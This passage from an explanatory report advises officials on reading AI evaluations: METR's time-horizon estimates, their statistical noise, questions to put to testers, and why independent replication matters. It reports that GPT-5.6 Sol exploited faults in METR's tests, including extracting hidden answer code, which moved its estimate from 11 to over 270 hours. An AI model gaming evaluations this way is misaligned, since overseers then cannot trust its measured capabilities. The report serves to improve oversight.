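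The gap exists outside security too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics such as medical advice and conspiracy theories. Their scores on standard tests barely changed, so an official who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

### When models outgrow the tests

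METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To measure a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. METR (2026) explained in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the best models were completing some of the hardest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also depend on METR's choice of statistical curve, and reasonable alternatives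 would shorten recent models' time horizons by up to 35%.

In June the difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

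| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

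METR has since made its tests harder. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence on models' ability to help with AI research. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

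A model can have a long time horizon and still perform poorly at work that is hard to mark automatically. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs, which involve other people and unclear goals. METR (2026) also reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. He is a commentator relying on figures that companies chose to release, but his argument gives officials a reason to ask for data on real work as well as test scores.

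### Questions an official can ask

Officials can ask about these problems without understanding the code. Each question in the table would have exposed a weakness in one of the results above.

| Question for the testers | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model did you test? | A stronger Mythos was already in use when AISI reported the Cooling Tower failure. |
| If the model failed, where did it stop? | Mythos got stuck on ordinary IT, not on industrial controls. |
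| Could an attacker afford more computing than you used? | Mythos was still improving at AISI's limit. |
| If the model succeeded, how did you check for cheating? | Cheating moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. |
| What would people face in real life that your test left out? | AISI's networks had no defenders, and the novices had a laboratory ready to use. |
| Was the study big enough to detect an effect that would worry us? | The novice trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. |
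| Is this result within the range your tests can measure? | METR's tasks were too short for the best models. |

Officials should also ask what result would change their decision, preferably before the test begins. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from what the decision-maker needs to know, then choosing tests and setting the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. If a minister would issue the same warning whether a model's time horizon was 11 hours or 270, METR's uncertainty need not delay her, but she needs better evidence if she would restrict the model only at the higher figure.

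"We don't know" can be a good answer to any of these questions. AISI and METR themselves published most of the weaknesses in the table, which is a reason to trust them. An official should worry more about a team that claims to have no such problems.

### What a second team would add

A second team can check whether a result depended on luck, a mistake or the first team's choices. This matters especially for red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results can change with the team's members, their instructions and the number of attack rounds they try. They add that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers with little time or access often miss faults.

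How much a second result adds depends on how much the second test differs from the first. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time by exploiting a fault in the test. By Bayes' theorem, one pass raises her estimate to 90%. A pass on a separate test of the same quality, with different faults, raises it to about 99%. But if the second team reuses the first team's test, the same fault can cause both passes, so her estimate should stay close to 90%.

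Epoch AI's review of Mythos usefully drew on tests by other organisations, but it also included AISI's results, so it was not fully independent of them. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that AISI had run several joint tests with its American counterpart. Joint testing helps each team notice the other's mistakes, but teams that agree on a method beforehand may both miss the same problems. A sceptical official would learn more if the second team designed its own test and did not see the first team's result until it had finished.

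Developers can make it difficult for a second team to check a finding, because they decide who may test an unreleased model. Checking also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and a biology trial can take months. Officials needn't wait for a second team before telling companies to update their software, which is worth doing even if the first result turns out to be wrong. They have much more reason to wait before banning a model or telling the public that one is safe.
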